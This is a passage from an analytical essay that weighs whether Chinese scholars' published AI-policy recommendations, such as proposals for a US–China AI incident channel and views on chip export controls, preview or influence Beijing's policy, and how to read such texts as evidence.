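| Legal scholars: unofficial proposal on AI exports | By July 2026 | The same draft, October 2026 |
| Xiao: better communication about major AI incidents | Before the May 2026 summit | Agreement with Washington on an incident channel, September 2026 |

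Lu and Cai's article is mostly explanation after the fact. In their conclusion they advise China to propose inclusive and practical rules for AI, then call Xi's Global Governance Initiative of September 2025 the "concentrated embodiment" (集中体现) of this. They submitted the article on 8 July, so they must have added the reference to the initiative later. The journal dates the revision to 18 September, but the article cites an American rule of 29 September and a law firm's note of 1 October, so the printed dates of a Chinese journal article are only a rough guide to when its authors had an idea.

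Scholars in China often attach a proposal to one of the leader's initiatives, which makes it safer to publish and easier for an official to use. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Lu and Cai were merely flattering Xi. But this practice makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to tell whether the scholar or the leader had the idea first.

A scholar's recommendation can also match later policy because both draw on a shared source, such as Xi's April 2025 instructions to the Politburo. If a scholar recommends more AI applications in September and a ministry announces more in October, both may have read the same speech.

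The incident channel is the strongest case for influence. Xiao's chapter opens with the growing talk of Trump's coming visit to China, so Xiao must have written it before the summit, although CISS published it afterwards. The agreement on a channel came months later. But Xiao mentions that some people already expected the leaders to discuss AI, so the subject was not new. Lu and Cai had recommended an emergency channel in 2025, but they modeled it on the American-Soviet hotline, which American experts know at least as well as Chinese experts do. The channel also needed Washington's agreement, so American participants in the talks between CISS and Brookings could claim as much credit as Chinese ones.

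Qi Haotian writes in the same report that Track 2 talks on military AI have had "actual policy influence" (实际政策影响), but gives no example. Qi says the next goal should be to break down barriers between departments and bring the results of the talks into military decisions. This suggests the talks have influenced diplomats more easily than commanders.

Matching details would be better evidence of influence than matching dates. Qi proposed a specific list of facts for the two sides to exchange. If the channel's working rules included the same items, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence. By early December 2026, neither government appeared to have published such rules.

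Huang's advice to stay open, by contrast, shows that a Chinese scholar can publish specific advice that the government does not follow, so not every such essay previews policy.

### Reading a public text as evidence

CICIR's two forecasts from the spring of 2025 show how much the audience can matter. On WeChat, the CICIR institute that Li Yan directs told Chinese readers to expect ever tighter chip controls. In English, Li and Fan wrote about American companies that wanted looser ones. Li may have believed both, since the first text was about what Washington would do and the second about what American business wanted. But each also suited its readers, because a warning of more pressure helps the case for Chinese self-reliance, and Americans who read that the controls hurt American companies may start to doubt the controls. The English forecast turned out to be more accurate, which is a reason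 not to assume that the Chinese version is always the frank one.

Even a text in Chinese may be written for foreigners. In a chapter of 肖 and colleagues, Xiao praises China's openness to talks on AI safety and asks Washington to change its thinking, but offers little that only a Chinese official could use. The chapter reads like an op-ed for Americans that CISS later put into a report. It is useful as evidence that CISS, which has ministry clients, was willing to put its name to the proposal just as the two governments were preparing to talk.

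Public texts also contain little advice for Beijing. Xiao's 2025 article on the Plan has none, and Cai and Wang give theirs only in the last paragraph, after pages on American strategy. If these authors also write memos for officials, their specific recommendations are probably there. They may have opinions on questions they don't address publicly, such as what Beijing should offer Washington in return for looser chip controls.

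The most informative passages are usually those the author's institution would not welcome. Examples are CAICT's finding that Chinese models lag in reasoning, when its ministry would have liked a better result, and Huang's complaints about wasted research money. Praise for open models is less informative because the government, the companies and the scholars all have reasons to offer it.

Officials in Beijing can also learn what Washington is doing without relying on scholars. The industry ministry's researchers at CCID, for example, translated the whole AI Diffusion Rule for government departments. The mistakes in Lu and Cai's article may therefore have done little damage inside the ministries. They are more likely to mislead other scholars, who cite journal articles and may repeat the sentence about the dam as Vance's own words.
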